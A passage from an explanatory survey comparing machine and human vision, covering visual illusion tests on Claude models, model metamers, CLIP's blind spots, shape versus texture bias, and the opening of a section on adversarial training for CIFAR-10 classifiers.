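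- the same, after telling it what kind of illusion
- the same, after telling it the illusion's name
- the same, after telling it that the lines are equal

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended thinking off and on. With three phrasings of each question and 16 repetitions, each of the four settings produced 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers, for a total of 460,800.

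Thirteen of the illusions involve a choice between two sides. For these Watanabe calculated

D = n(illusion side) / (n(illusion side) + n(other side)),

using the normal and reversed images together and leaving out answers of "same". A model that always answers "top" picks the illusion side on every normal image and on no reversed one, so its D is 0.5. If its answers follow the fins, D is 1.

The other twelve illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture seems to move. For these the measure is

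Δ = p(illusion answer, normal or reversed image) − p(illusion answer, control image).

A model that recognises the general shape of a figure and always labels it as moving gets a Δ of 0. Watanabe called an effect stimulus-driven if the 95% confidence interval for D lay above 0.5 or the one for Δ lay above 0. For D, at least 10% of the answers also had to name a side.

| Setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance, after the truth | Average D, after the truth | Stimulus-driven illusions, after the truth |
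|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Asking for the physical fact almost eliminated illusion answers in every setting except Haiku without thinking. In the other three settings, the models also detected real differences, choosing correctly at least 99% of the time on control drawings in which one line or disc was 10% larger than the other or the shades differed by a similar amount.

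The models gave the illusion answers again when asked how the figures looked, even when the prompt stated the truth. The wording partly explains the high percentages, since "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites an answer other than "same", but it does not explain why the answers switched sides when the fins did. Twelve illusions, including the Müller-Lyer figure and the checker shadow, were stimulus-driven in all settings except Haiku without thinking. The models' answers did not follow the vertical-horizontal illusion in any setting. In that illusion, an upright line looks longer to people than a flat line of equal length.

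The false statements gave similar evidence. On control images, when Sonnet named a side, it named the one the statement favoured about 84% of the time. On illusion images, its answers mostly contradicted the statement and followed the illusion.

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer to the control version as well. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. In the control the notches face outward and people see no triangle, but the models reported one in 90% to 100% of cases. Sonnet did so more often for the control than for the real illusion. The models also reported a spiral in the untwisted version of the Fraser spiral, and motion in control versions of the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings. In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking showed that they named the illusion and its typical answer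 before giving their own.

The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, shows that one model can use both routes. Both models said that the control rings rotate. Haiku chose the same direction for the normal and reversed rings. When Sonnet with thinking was asked the neutral question about these rings, 99% of its answers gave the direction that people see.

Watanabe offers two explanations for the stimulus-driven answers. These answers resemble human illusions, which persist after people learn the truth, so the way the models process the picture may produce a similar effect. Alternatively, the models may have learned how people describe the appearance of such figures. Watanabe concludes that the data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. D rules out a fixed preference for one side, but a model could also get a perfect D by identifying which line has outward fins and applying a learned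 association between such lines and looking longer.

W. H. R. Rivers's 1901 method might help here. Researchers could vary the real lengths while keeping the fins, and find the difference at which a model labels the lines equal. If the illusion arises from how the model processes the picture, this difference should change smoothly with the length and angle of the fins, even in combinations that don't appear in textbooks. Watanabe added real differences only to drawings without fins, so the experiment did not measure how large the models' illusions are. It also included no human participants, and some of the new drawings may affect people less than the classic ones do.

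### An illusion that the tested networks lack

Researchers at York University in Toronto avoided the problem of networks recognising famous figures by using an illusion that depends on what the viewer saw before the picture. In the motion aftereffect, watching steady motion in one direction makes a stationary object seem displaced in the opposite direction. The picture of the object is ordinary, so a network cannot recognise it as a known illusion.

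Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object*, had 22 people watch drifting stripes for 30 seconds, and again for shorter periods between trials. They then saw a picture for a tenth of a second and clicked where the centre of the object had been. After rightward motion their clicks shifted 0.20 degrees of visual angle to the left, and after leftward motion 0.13 degrees to the right. The two shifts add up to 0.33 degrees, about 4% of the picture's width.

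The researchers also recorded from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system important for recognising objects. They trained a simple linear model to estimate an object's position from the neurons' activity, then applied it unchanged to activity recorded after the monkeys had watched stripes moving left or right. Its estimates shifted opposite to the motion, and differed by 0.84 degrees between the two directions. Most of this difference came from rightward motion, and the shift after leftward motion was not statistically significant. The monkeys did not report what they saw, so the match with human perception is indirect.

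An ordinary image network keeps no trace of earlier pictures, so it must give the same position every time. To make the test fairer, the researchers gave five such networks artificial fatigue, in which each unit's activity declined at rates measured in the monkeys' neurons. The average shifts were still below 0.002 degrees. They also tested two networks that process video. ConvRNN had no shift in the human direction. SlowFast shifted 0.019 degrees in the human direction, about 17 times less than people do.

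The result for SlowFast is less settled than the others because an earlier conference abstract reported a different one. *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2024) found that SlowFast shifted much as the monkeys' neurons did. The 2026 study also left out PredNet, the network that predicted rotation in a still picture. It tested two video networks, which is a small sample for judging what video training can produce.

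The researchers then calculated how motion had changed the monkeys' neural activity and applied the same transformation to the networks' internal values. The positions read from the networks shifted as they had in the monkeys. This shows that the networks' internal values can represent the illusion, but the transformation came from data that already contained it. The researchers think that fatigue alone fails because it weakens responses but does not change their pattern according to the direction of motion. They suggest that networks may need connections between units that respond to motion and units that respond to form.

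### When lacking an illusion is a failure

The object had not moved, so the networks, unlike people, judged its position correctly. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), which reported the study's publication in *Current Biology*, treats the missing illusion as a defect, but whether it is one depends on what the network is for.

Seeing illusions is a drawback in a network meant to measure the world. Ullman notes that people may not want a self-driving car to share human misjudgements, and Watanabe and colleagues warned in 2018 that such an error could be fatal in some applications. But a network meant to predict what people will see should reproduce their illusions. For example, a program that checks the design of a road sign or an instrument panel should report that one line will look longer than another, even if they are equal in length.

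A vision-language model may have to report both what is physically in a picture and how the picture looks to people. In Watanabe's experiment, Sonnet usually gave the physical fact when asked for it and the human impression when asked how a picture looked. This is useful whether it comes from processing the picture or from reading about it. The models' answers about the control images were wrong by either standard, because the models reported triangles and motion that are not there and that people do not see.

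A missing illusion can also mean that a useful ability is missing. People misjudge the checker shadow because they discount shadows to see the colour of a surface. A program that only reads pixel values would correctly report that the two squares are the same grey, but it could not tell which one has lighter paint. But a missing illusion is only a hint, so researchers have to test the ability itself. The 17-layer noise remover, for example, lacked the brightness illusions because it removed noise better than the networks that had them.

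For the motion aftereffect, the York researchers suggest that adaptation helps keep perception stable as the input changes. They have not shown that networks without the illusion do worse at any practical task. In their measurements without prior motion, several of the networks gave object positions more accurately than the recorded neurons did.

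## Different inputs that a network treats as the same

In the checker shadow illusion, two identical greys look different. Physically different lights can also look identical. A sodium street lamp gives off light of almost a single yellow wavelength, and a mixture of red and green light in the right proportions can look exactly the same to the eye, although a prism reveals the difference. Colour scientists call such lights metamers.

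Metamers exist because people see colour with only three types of cone cell. Each cone adds up the light it receives at all wavelengths, weighted by its sensitivity to each. If a cone has a sensitivity of 0.2 to one wavelength and 0.4 to another, two units of the first have the same effect on it as one unit of the second. Measuring a light at 31 wavelengths gives 31 numbers, which the cones reduce to three. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the light without changing any cone's response. People cannot learn to see these changes, because the cones send the same signals with or without them.

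An image classifier discards far more. It turns the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image into perhaps 1,000 scores, so it must have metamers too. Most of this loss is useful. Invariance becomes excessive when the network's answer stays the same although the correct answer has changed:

ŷ(x′) = ŷ(x), but y(x′) ≠ y(x).

Here ŷ is the network's answer and y is the label people give. The small perturbations described earlier change ŷ but not y.

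Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that networks are both too sensitive to irrelevant changes in an image and too insensitive to relevant ones. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could alter the category-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations, the values its inner units compute. They attributed this partly to cross-entropy, the standard measure of a classifier's error, which depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose that every fire engine in the training set is red and has a ladder, and nothing else is red. Once the network identifies fire engines by colour, its error and gradient are close to zero, so training does little to make it respond to ladders as well.

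### From noise to a matching image

To find out what a network ignores without guessing in advance, researchers can search for its metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, began by running a photograph through a network and recording all the activations A at one stage. They then gave the network an image of random noise, recorded its activations A′ at the same stage, and used the gradient with respect to the pixels to reduce

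‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

The search took 24,000 steps, with the maximum step size halving every 3,000. The procedure did not push the image to look like the photograph or different from it. In these networks, each stage depends only on the one before. Two images that match at one stage therefore match at every later stage, including the final scores, but they can still differ at earlier stages.

The match is never exact, so the researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Its activations also had to resemble the photograph's more closely than those of randomly paired training images resembled each other.

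They made metamers of 400 photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and knife. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose among 16 icons. Under these conditions, people recognise about 90% of ordinary photographs, while guessing would get about 6% right.

Metamers from the early stages of a network mostly looked like the original photograph. People recognised metamers from later stages less well, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last stages of all ten standard networks tested, including five trained on especially large datasets. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result. Their late metamers sounded like noise to people asked to pick the word from a list of 793.

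A failed search does not explain why the metamers were hard to recognise. The activations matched closely, and small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised. Training with human labels is not the cause either. Late metamers were about as hard to recognise when they came from four networks trained without labels, which had learned to give similar activations to different crops of the same photograph. Reducing a network's reliance on texture did not make its metamers easier to recognise. Favouring smooth images during the search helped somewhat, but it also hides part of what the network ignores.

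A network that fails this test does not see as people do, but one that passes may not either. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself.

### What other networks make of the metamers

The researchers also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which mostly failed to recognise those from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet50. Across 219 stages of different networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Much of the excess invariance is therefore specific to each network, whereas adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Two networks can learn to use the same fragile patterns and still discard different information, and a metamer only has to preserve the information that one of them keeps.

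Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, both for people and for other networks, but training on random noise of the same size did not. People still recognised metamers from late layers less well than photographs, and having only 16 categories to choose from raised their scores.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported a seemingly opposite result, that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the correct label but not the network's answer. This is probably because adversarial training rewards a network for giving the same label to every image within the perturbation limit. If that limit is large enough to turn one object into another, the network learns to ignore the difference. The two findings are compatible, because Jacobsen searched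 for changes close to a given image, while Feather's team started from noise, far from any photograph. Adversarial training may remove many strange invariances far from real images while adding a few near them.

More robust networks do not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this was mostly because networks with adversarial training differed from those without it. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust to small perturbations, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That version had added filters that blur the signal before each reduction in resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns.

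People may also have private metamers, in which case having them would be a general property of recognition systems. As with adversarial examples, nobody can run the search on a person. Feather and colleagues doubt the idea because changes to training and design reduced networks' private invariances, which shows that a recognition system need not have so many. Their result is a reason to expect fewer in people, but it does not measure how many they have. *MAME*, a later method, uses people's responses to guide the exploration of metamers and may eventually help answer the question.

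### Photographs that one encoder confuses

A metamer that looks like noise will hardly ever turn up in ordinary use. To find real photographs that a network confuses, researchers can compare two encoders. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied this method to the vision encoder CLIP, which learned by matching images to their captions. The comparison was DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone. The usual measure of how alike two images are to an encoder is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, u and v:

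u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The researchers searched ImageNet and another large collection for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. These thresholds correspond to angles of less than 18 degrees in CLIP and more than 53 degrees in DINOv2. If CLIP gives two clearly different pictures nearly the same list of numbers, the list must leave out something about at least one of them. The search needs no labels, and a person only has to look at the pairs it returns.

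The researchers used these pairs to build a test called MMVP, which has 150 pairs and 300 questions. They asked about details that CLIP had missed, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing scores 25%. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures because it can't tell them apart gets half of the questions right but none of the pairs.

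Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V, the strongest model tested, got both questions right in 38.7% of the pairs, and all the other models except Gemini scored below 25%. The human figure counts single questions, but even if each volunteer's mistakes all fell in different pairs, people got both questions right in at least 91% of the pairs. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed GPT-4V's score by less than two points, so a preference for one option does not explain its low score.

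Models tended to fail on the same kinds of question as CLIP. Across nine kinds, the correlation with CLIP's performance was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP, but only 0.31 for GPT-4V. Nine points are few, and some kinds of question may be harder for any system, so replacing some of the CLIP features is a better test of whether CLIP contributes to the failures. Giving the original LLaVA a mixture of 25% CLIP and 75% DINOv2 features raised its score from 5.5% to 18.7%, but it followed instructions less well. Giving it both sets of features side by side raised the score to 16.7% without this drawback. The encoder was therefore part of the problem, though the model with both encoders still scored far below people.

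### Larger encoders and newer models

The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the questions into general patterns, and it found nine. They then made a second test with 15 pairs per pattern. For each pair, an encoder had to match two pictures to two short descriptions. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of four of the ten encoders got right, overall and for three of the patterns.

| Encoder | Parameters (billions) | All nine patterns | Orientation | State, such as wet or dry ground | Colour |
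|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.4 | 19.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 53.3 |
| SigLIP | 0.9 | 37.8 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| DFN | 1.0 | 39.3 | 20.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| EVA02 | 5.0 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

According to *Eyes Wide Shut?*, larger encoders and more training data helped only with colour and the state of objects, and not with the other seven patterns: orientation, counting, the relative position of objects, viewpoint, written text, physical structure, and whether some feature is present at all. One pair changes a pattern's score by 6.7 points, so small differences mean little. However, SigLIP and DFN improved on viewpoint from 13.3% to 53.3%. The encoder with five billion parameters did no better on orientation than the original.

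The comparison also favors the newer encoders. The researchers found the original pairs by looking for pictures that one version of CLIP confused, so that version was bound to do badly. A new search on DFN would find the pairs that DFN confuses, and this test doesn't show how many there are.

CLIP's training may explain why its blind spot for orientation is so persistent. The encoder is trained to match each image to the right caption in a large batch. Captions often mention colours but seldom which way a dog is facing, so an encoder that ignores direction can match them almost as well. Training on more captions of the same sort would not change that.

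Correcting a finished encoder has had modest results. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP further on captions while also teaching it which images DINOv2 places close together. The refined encoder scored 24.2% on the matching test, up from 19.0% with an earlier refinement method. When they put it into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model, the average score on eight benchmarks did not change. They note that methods using feedback from image generators improve fine visual detail more but need more computing.

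Complete vision-language models have improved much more. In *AMVICC*, Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) gave the original 300 questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and averaged the scores for pairs over nine patterns. Llama 3.2 90B, an open model, scored highest at 84%, an oddly large lead for an older model. GPT-4o got 71%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% and Claude Opus 4.1 69%, while Grok 4 was lowest at 40%. The questions had been public since January 2024, so some models may have learned from them.

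The remaining errors are concentrated in a few patterns. On average the models got 80% of the pairs about whether a feature is present right and 75% of those about colour, but only 57% for orientation, 56% for counting and 52% for relative position. These last three are among the patterns that larger encoders had not fixed.

Newer models still struggle with some of these tasks on other tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) compared eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. None scored above 27.5% on its counting tasks, while the best score on mirror perception was 79.7%. These scores do not show whether the encoder lost the information or a later part of the model failed to use it.

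### Letting a language model name the failures

The search by disagreement began with text, when Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used it on the half of CLIP that encodes sentences. Many image generators relied on this half to process a user's prompt. If two prompts with different meanings get nearly the same list of numbers, the generator will draw much the same picture for both, and at least one picture will be wrong. Comparing the lists is faster because no pictures have to be generated.

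Their system, MultiMon, works in three steps:

- It compares every pair of sentences in a large collection and keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP encodes most alike, provided that a second encoder, trained on text alone, gives them a similarity below 0.7.
- It gives all 150 pairs to a language model and asks what general types of failure lie behind them.
- It asks a language model to write new pairs from each description, and checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

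The last step tests the explanation, because a description that merely sounded plausible would not produce new collisions. GPT-4 named 14 failures, including ignoring negation, confusing "few" with "many", and mixing up spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88. The researchers found that about 65% of pairs at that level led to a wrong picture.

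Most of the information about these weaknesses came from the collisions, although earlier researchers had described some of them and GPT-4 might have learned those from its training data. When Tong and colleagues left out the 150 pairs and just asked GPT-4 for likely failures, it listed only two of the 14, and on average 29% of the new pairs succeeded.

Two of the researchers judged images from four generators without knowing where the prompts had come from. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% when the language model had started from random pairs of captions. A video generator asked for "a wind turbine at rest" also made a similar mistake, showing the turbine turning, and a program that makes three-dimensional scenes put eight chairs at a table instead of four.

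Many products used CLIP and so shared its failures. To fix those failures, developers would have had to repair CLIP and also retrain most of the systems built on it.

### Failures that both encoders share

Search by disagreement misses blind spots that both encoders share. For example, if neither CLIP nor DINOv2 encoded the time on a clock face, two photographs of the same clock, one at three o'clock and one at nine, would have a high similarity in both encoders, and the search would discard them as near-duplicates.

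There is some evidence that text encoders share many of these failures. Tong and colleagues gave 27 prompts that had exposed CLIP's failures to two image generators, DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3. DeepFloyd uses a different text encoder, called T5, and OpenAI has not disclosed which encoder DALL-E 3 uses. Both generators failed about 70% of the time. The prompts came from the paper's illustrations and were probably among the more striking cases, so the rate for typical prompts may be lower. Tong and colleagues suspect that the encoders' training data share gaps. When they repeated the search on T5, they also found failures that CLIP did not have, such as confusion about which person a pronoun refers to.

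A different second encoder would expose some of the missed failures, but not those it shares with the first. The search is also limited to pairs in the collection. One set of sentences revealed that CLIP confuses past and future events, and another revealed that it confuses numbers, but neither revealed both.

The metamer search avoids the problem of shared failures by using people as the comparison. If every network ignored the clock hands, a person would still notice that they were missing from the metamer. But people have to look at every image, which limits the number researchers can test. Feather and colleagues suggest screening metamers with other networks first, because those networks predict human recognition so well. That would save time, but it would again miss whatever all the networks ignore.

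## Objects reduced to their outlines

Unlike a metamer search, an experiment in psychology usually begins with a guess about what the viewer ignores. Psychologists list the cues a viewer could use to recognise an object, such as its outline, colour or surface pattern, and alter pictures so that only some remain. A black silhouette keeps the outline of a cat and removes the fur, while a close-up of fur does the opposite. Anyone who still recognises the cat did not need the missing cue. Psychologists can also combine cues from two different objects in one picture and record which cue the viewer's answer matches. Both techniques work on networks and people, as long as both groups choose from the same list of answers.

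Interest in texture, the fine and often repeating pattern of a surface, grew out of an earlier study in which researchers degraded photographs in twelve ways and showed them to people and three well-known networks. People coped better with nearly all of the distortions, and the networks' mistakes resembled people's less as the pictures got worse. Networks trained on one distortion did better than people on it but still did badly on others. Robert Geirhos, then a graduate student in Tübingen, where the study was done, explained in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that even a little noise quickly ruins a picture's local structure but leaves the object's shape mostly intact. That would explain the networks' trouble with noise if they recognised objects mainly by texture.

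### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested this idea with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The images were made by style transfer, which adjusts a picture until a network's later activations match those for, say, a photograph of a cat, while the correlations between activations match those for elephant skin. People still see a cat. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, gave one such picture a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, 26.4% of being an indri and 9.6% of being a black swan. All other categories, including every kind of cat, shared the remaining 0.1%.

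The full experiment had 16 categories. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose a category. The usual summary of the results is the shape bias,

n(shape) / (n(shape) + n(texture)),

where n(shape) counts the answers that match the picture's shape and n(texture) those that match its texture. It leaves out answers that match neither. People had a shape bias of 96% and ResNet-50 one of 22%.

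Style transfer may exaggerate the difference because it defines texture by a network's own activations. It therefore copies whatever that type of network detects as texture, which may be more than a person would notice on an elephant's skin.

Networks can identify the objects in many ordinary photographs from texture. BagNets combine evidence from small patches of an image without using the patches' positions. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Such patches contain real evidence about an object's category, but people mostly do not use it. The same is true of the faint patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit.

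Geirhos and his collaborators then changed the training data to make texture useless. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label, so that a cat might have the brushstrokes of a seascape. Even after training on these pictures, the small-patch BagNet had a top-five accuracy of only 10% on them, while ResNet-50 reached 79%. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81%, which showed that its design had not prevented it from using shape. It was also more accurate on images with many kinds of distortion that were absent from its training. On ordinary photographs, its top-five accuracy was 83%, compared with 93% after normal training. Training on both kinds of picture, and then on ordinary photographs alone, raised its accuracy slightly above that of normal training.

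### Larger networks choose shape more often

Networks trained on far more images came closer to people's shape bias without any repainting of the images. In 2023 Google reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, an image network with 22 billion parameters trained on about four billion images. Another Google team turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier. They added noise to a picture, had Imagen remove the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label that gave the best restoration. Imagen's shape bias was 99%, slightly above people's.

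| Viewer | Trained on | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | repainted ImageNet | 81% |
| ViT-22B | about four billion images | 87% |
| People | – | 96% |
| Imagen | images with captions | 99% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs does not explain this ordering. Among the four networks with normal ImageNet training, AlexNet is the least accurate and has the highest shape bias. The later gains came with changes in the amount and kind of data, network size and the training task, often several at once, so the table cannot show how much size alone contributed.

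### What the ratio leaves out

A network can have a high shape bias without recognising many shapes. Suppose one network matches the shape in 90 of 100 cue-conflict images, the texture in 5 and neither in 5. Another matches the shape in 18, the texture in 1 and neither in 81. Both have a shape bias of about 95%, but the second fails to recognise most of the objects.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used computer models of objects, seen from many viewpoints, to make 120,000 images with substituted textures. In the version that preserved only the outer contour, five top-performing networks matched the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. That gives a shape bias of 35/(35 + 27), or 56%, a modest preference for shape, but the calculation leaves out the 38% of trials in which the networks identified neither cue.

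People identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. Their task was easier because the experimenters told them which to report, while the networks only had to label the picture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* adjusts for this by counting a network's answer as correct if it matched either the shape or the texture. The networks were still right only 61% of the time, well below people's score for shape alone.

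### Parts without a whole

Networks may also use shape differently from people. A cat's outline contains local shapes, such as the point of an ear, and a global shape, which is how the parts fit together. A network could recognize many cat outlines by finding pointed ears anywhere in the picture.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings but labelled some black silhouettes correctly. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* adds that they did poorly on silhouettes of animals, and that in an earlier experiment by Kubilius and colleagues networks got about 40% of silhouettes right. Baker's team also rearranged the parts of silhouettes that the networks had labelled correctly, which preserved much of the local contour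 but destroyed the overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead altered the fine detail of the contour and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed.

A network that ignores how parts are arranged can give two different objects the same label, which is the kind of collision that metamers reveal. This is a more serious problem than still labeling a scrambled cat "cat", which is not obviously a mistake, since the parts came from a cat.

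The distinction between local and global shape has also changed how researchers interpret the elephant-skinned cat. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that a cue-conflict image forces a choice, so it shows which cue a network favours but not how much the network depends on each. Its experiments suppress shape, texture and colour separately and compare the effects on people and networks. By this measure, standard networks depend mainly on local shape. Modern training methods reduce this dependence, and models trained on images together with text come closest to people. The 2025 and 2018 results disagree less than the title suggests, because both experiments find that standard networks rely on small pieces of the picture, and a small piece of an elephant's skin contains edges as well as texture.

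A test that depends only on arrangement needs two objects made from the same pieces. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes how to make such pairs with an image generator. Sixteen square patches form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so a network that only collects local evidence must fail, because that evidence is the same in both images. Scores varied widely across 86 models. Large models such as SigLIP2, which learned from images with text, and DINOv2 scored best. When the researchers stopped distant patches from influencing each other inside high-scoring networks, performance collapsed, which suggests that these networks had been relating distant parts of the picture. A high shape bias did not guarantee this ability. In a related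 comparison of 92 models, some with near-human shape bias were only slightly or moderately sensitive to the arrangement of parts.

### More than 200 networks and 240 pictures

In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a broader comparison in *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes the experiment. The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and tested people and more than 200 networks that differed in design and training. Some of the altered pictures were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable contour. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved the details inside each object but removed the usual single large outline.

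The tiled pictures make the experiment stricter than silhouettes alone would. A network might recognise silhouettes because its training data included many logos and road signs, but to match people it would also have to lose accuracy where they do. None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and all of them scored below people when recognition depended on the overall silhouette. According to Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle*, networks sometimes labelled a manipulated picture a crossword puzzle, which a regular grid of small objects does resemble a little.

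All of the more than 200 networks tested had the weakness, which is strong evidence that it is not specific to one design. This is weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because networks with different designs are often trained on the same collections of photographs. If relying on local detail works well on those photographs, all of the networks could have learned to do so from the same data.

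Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the problem is structural, not a matter of data or scale. But according to the same article, the leading hypothesis is that large sets of ordinary photographs reinforce networks' reliance on texture, and training on synthetic images or three-dimensional models is a possible remedy. If so, the problem is partly one of data. Comparing trained networks with people can show that none has matched human performance, but it cannot show that more or different training would fail.

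The ranking also doesn't measure how far the best networks are behind people. If people recognised 90% of a set of silhouettes, a network that recognised 85% and one that recognised 30% would both rank below them, but only the second would have a severe blind spot.

### Whether scale closes the gap

*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about scale, because its networks ranged from tiny to very large. The researchers tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. They drew each object's outline in black and white as short, separate pieces, and varied the number of pieces from 12% to 100% of the maximum. A viewer has to join the pieces into a shape to recognise the object. People saw the sparsest pictures first, so they could not rely on having seen a fuller version.

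People did well even with few pieces, while most of the networks scored barely above chance. This result is less damning than it sounds, because about half of the networks in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) were trained for the study, some of them very small and on only a few hundred images. The networks trained on about five billion images are more informative, and they began to approach human performance.

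The researchers also found a sign that the larger networks were doing something similar to people. People recognise an object more easily from short lines that follow its contour than from dots, which have no direction. In networks, this advantage grew with the size of the training set, and networks that had it did better at the task. Training networks specifically to join contours also raised their shape bias.

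More data may help simply because billions of images from the web include cartoons, icons, diagrams and silhouettes, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. A network that has seen thousands of drawings of bananas may recognise a banana's outline without having learned to use outlines in general. Researchers could test this by removing drawings and silhouettes from a large training set and checking whether the gain remains.

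Vision-language models still had trouble with whole shapes in 2025, despite their large training sets. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) showed them a picture of a shape and asked which of several other pictures contained the same one. This test avoids the problem of familiar objects because a model has to compare the shapes, not name them. When both the texture and the orientation of a flat shape changed, every model scored below 80%, while people scored close to 100%. Even when the models answered incorrectly, their explanations referred to real features of the shapes, so they had detected at least some of the information they needed. The New York experiment measured image recognition rather than shape matching, so the two results can't be combined into a single estimate of how far current models lag behind people.

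On cue-conflict images, the gap in shape bias between networks and people has closed. On tests that require the whole shape, larger training sets have narrowed the gap, but the New York team found no network that matched people. Scale therefore seems to improve networks' use of whole shapes, though more slowly than results on cue-conflict images suggest. Greater accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to further progress. In three sets of neural and behavioural data, networks became better models of primate vision as their accuracy rose, but this trend has reversed among the most accurate recent networks, which match or exceed people on standard tests.

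## The attempt to make a small image classifier robust

Networks' use of shape has improved mostly as a by-product of larger training sets, but researchers have spent more than ten years training networks specifically to resist small perturbations. They have tried most of their ideas on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, of which 10,000 form the test set. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon, so it has only 3,072 colour values. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of the test images right.

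In the standard challenge, the attacker has the network's weights and may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The public leaderboard RobustBench includes an ordinary network that correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images and 0% under attack.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with their one-step method. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues used a longer search and treated the whole procedure as a single problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

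min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where every entry of δ lies between −8/255 and 8/255. The inner part is the attacker's problem: for an image x with label y, find the perturbation δ that makes the error L as large as possible. The outer part is the engineer's: find weights θ that keep this worst error small on average.

Finding the true maximum would take far too long, so training programs approximate it. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used, one training step runs as follows:

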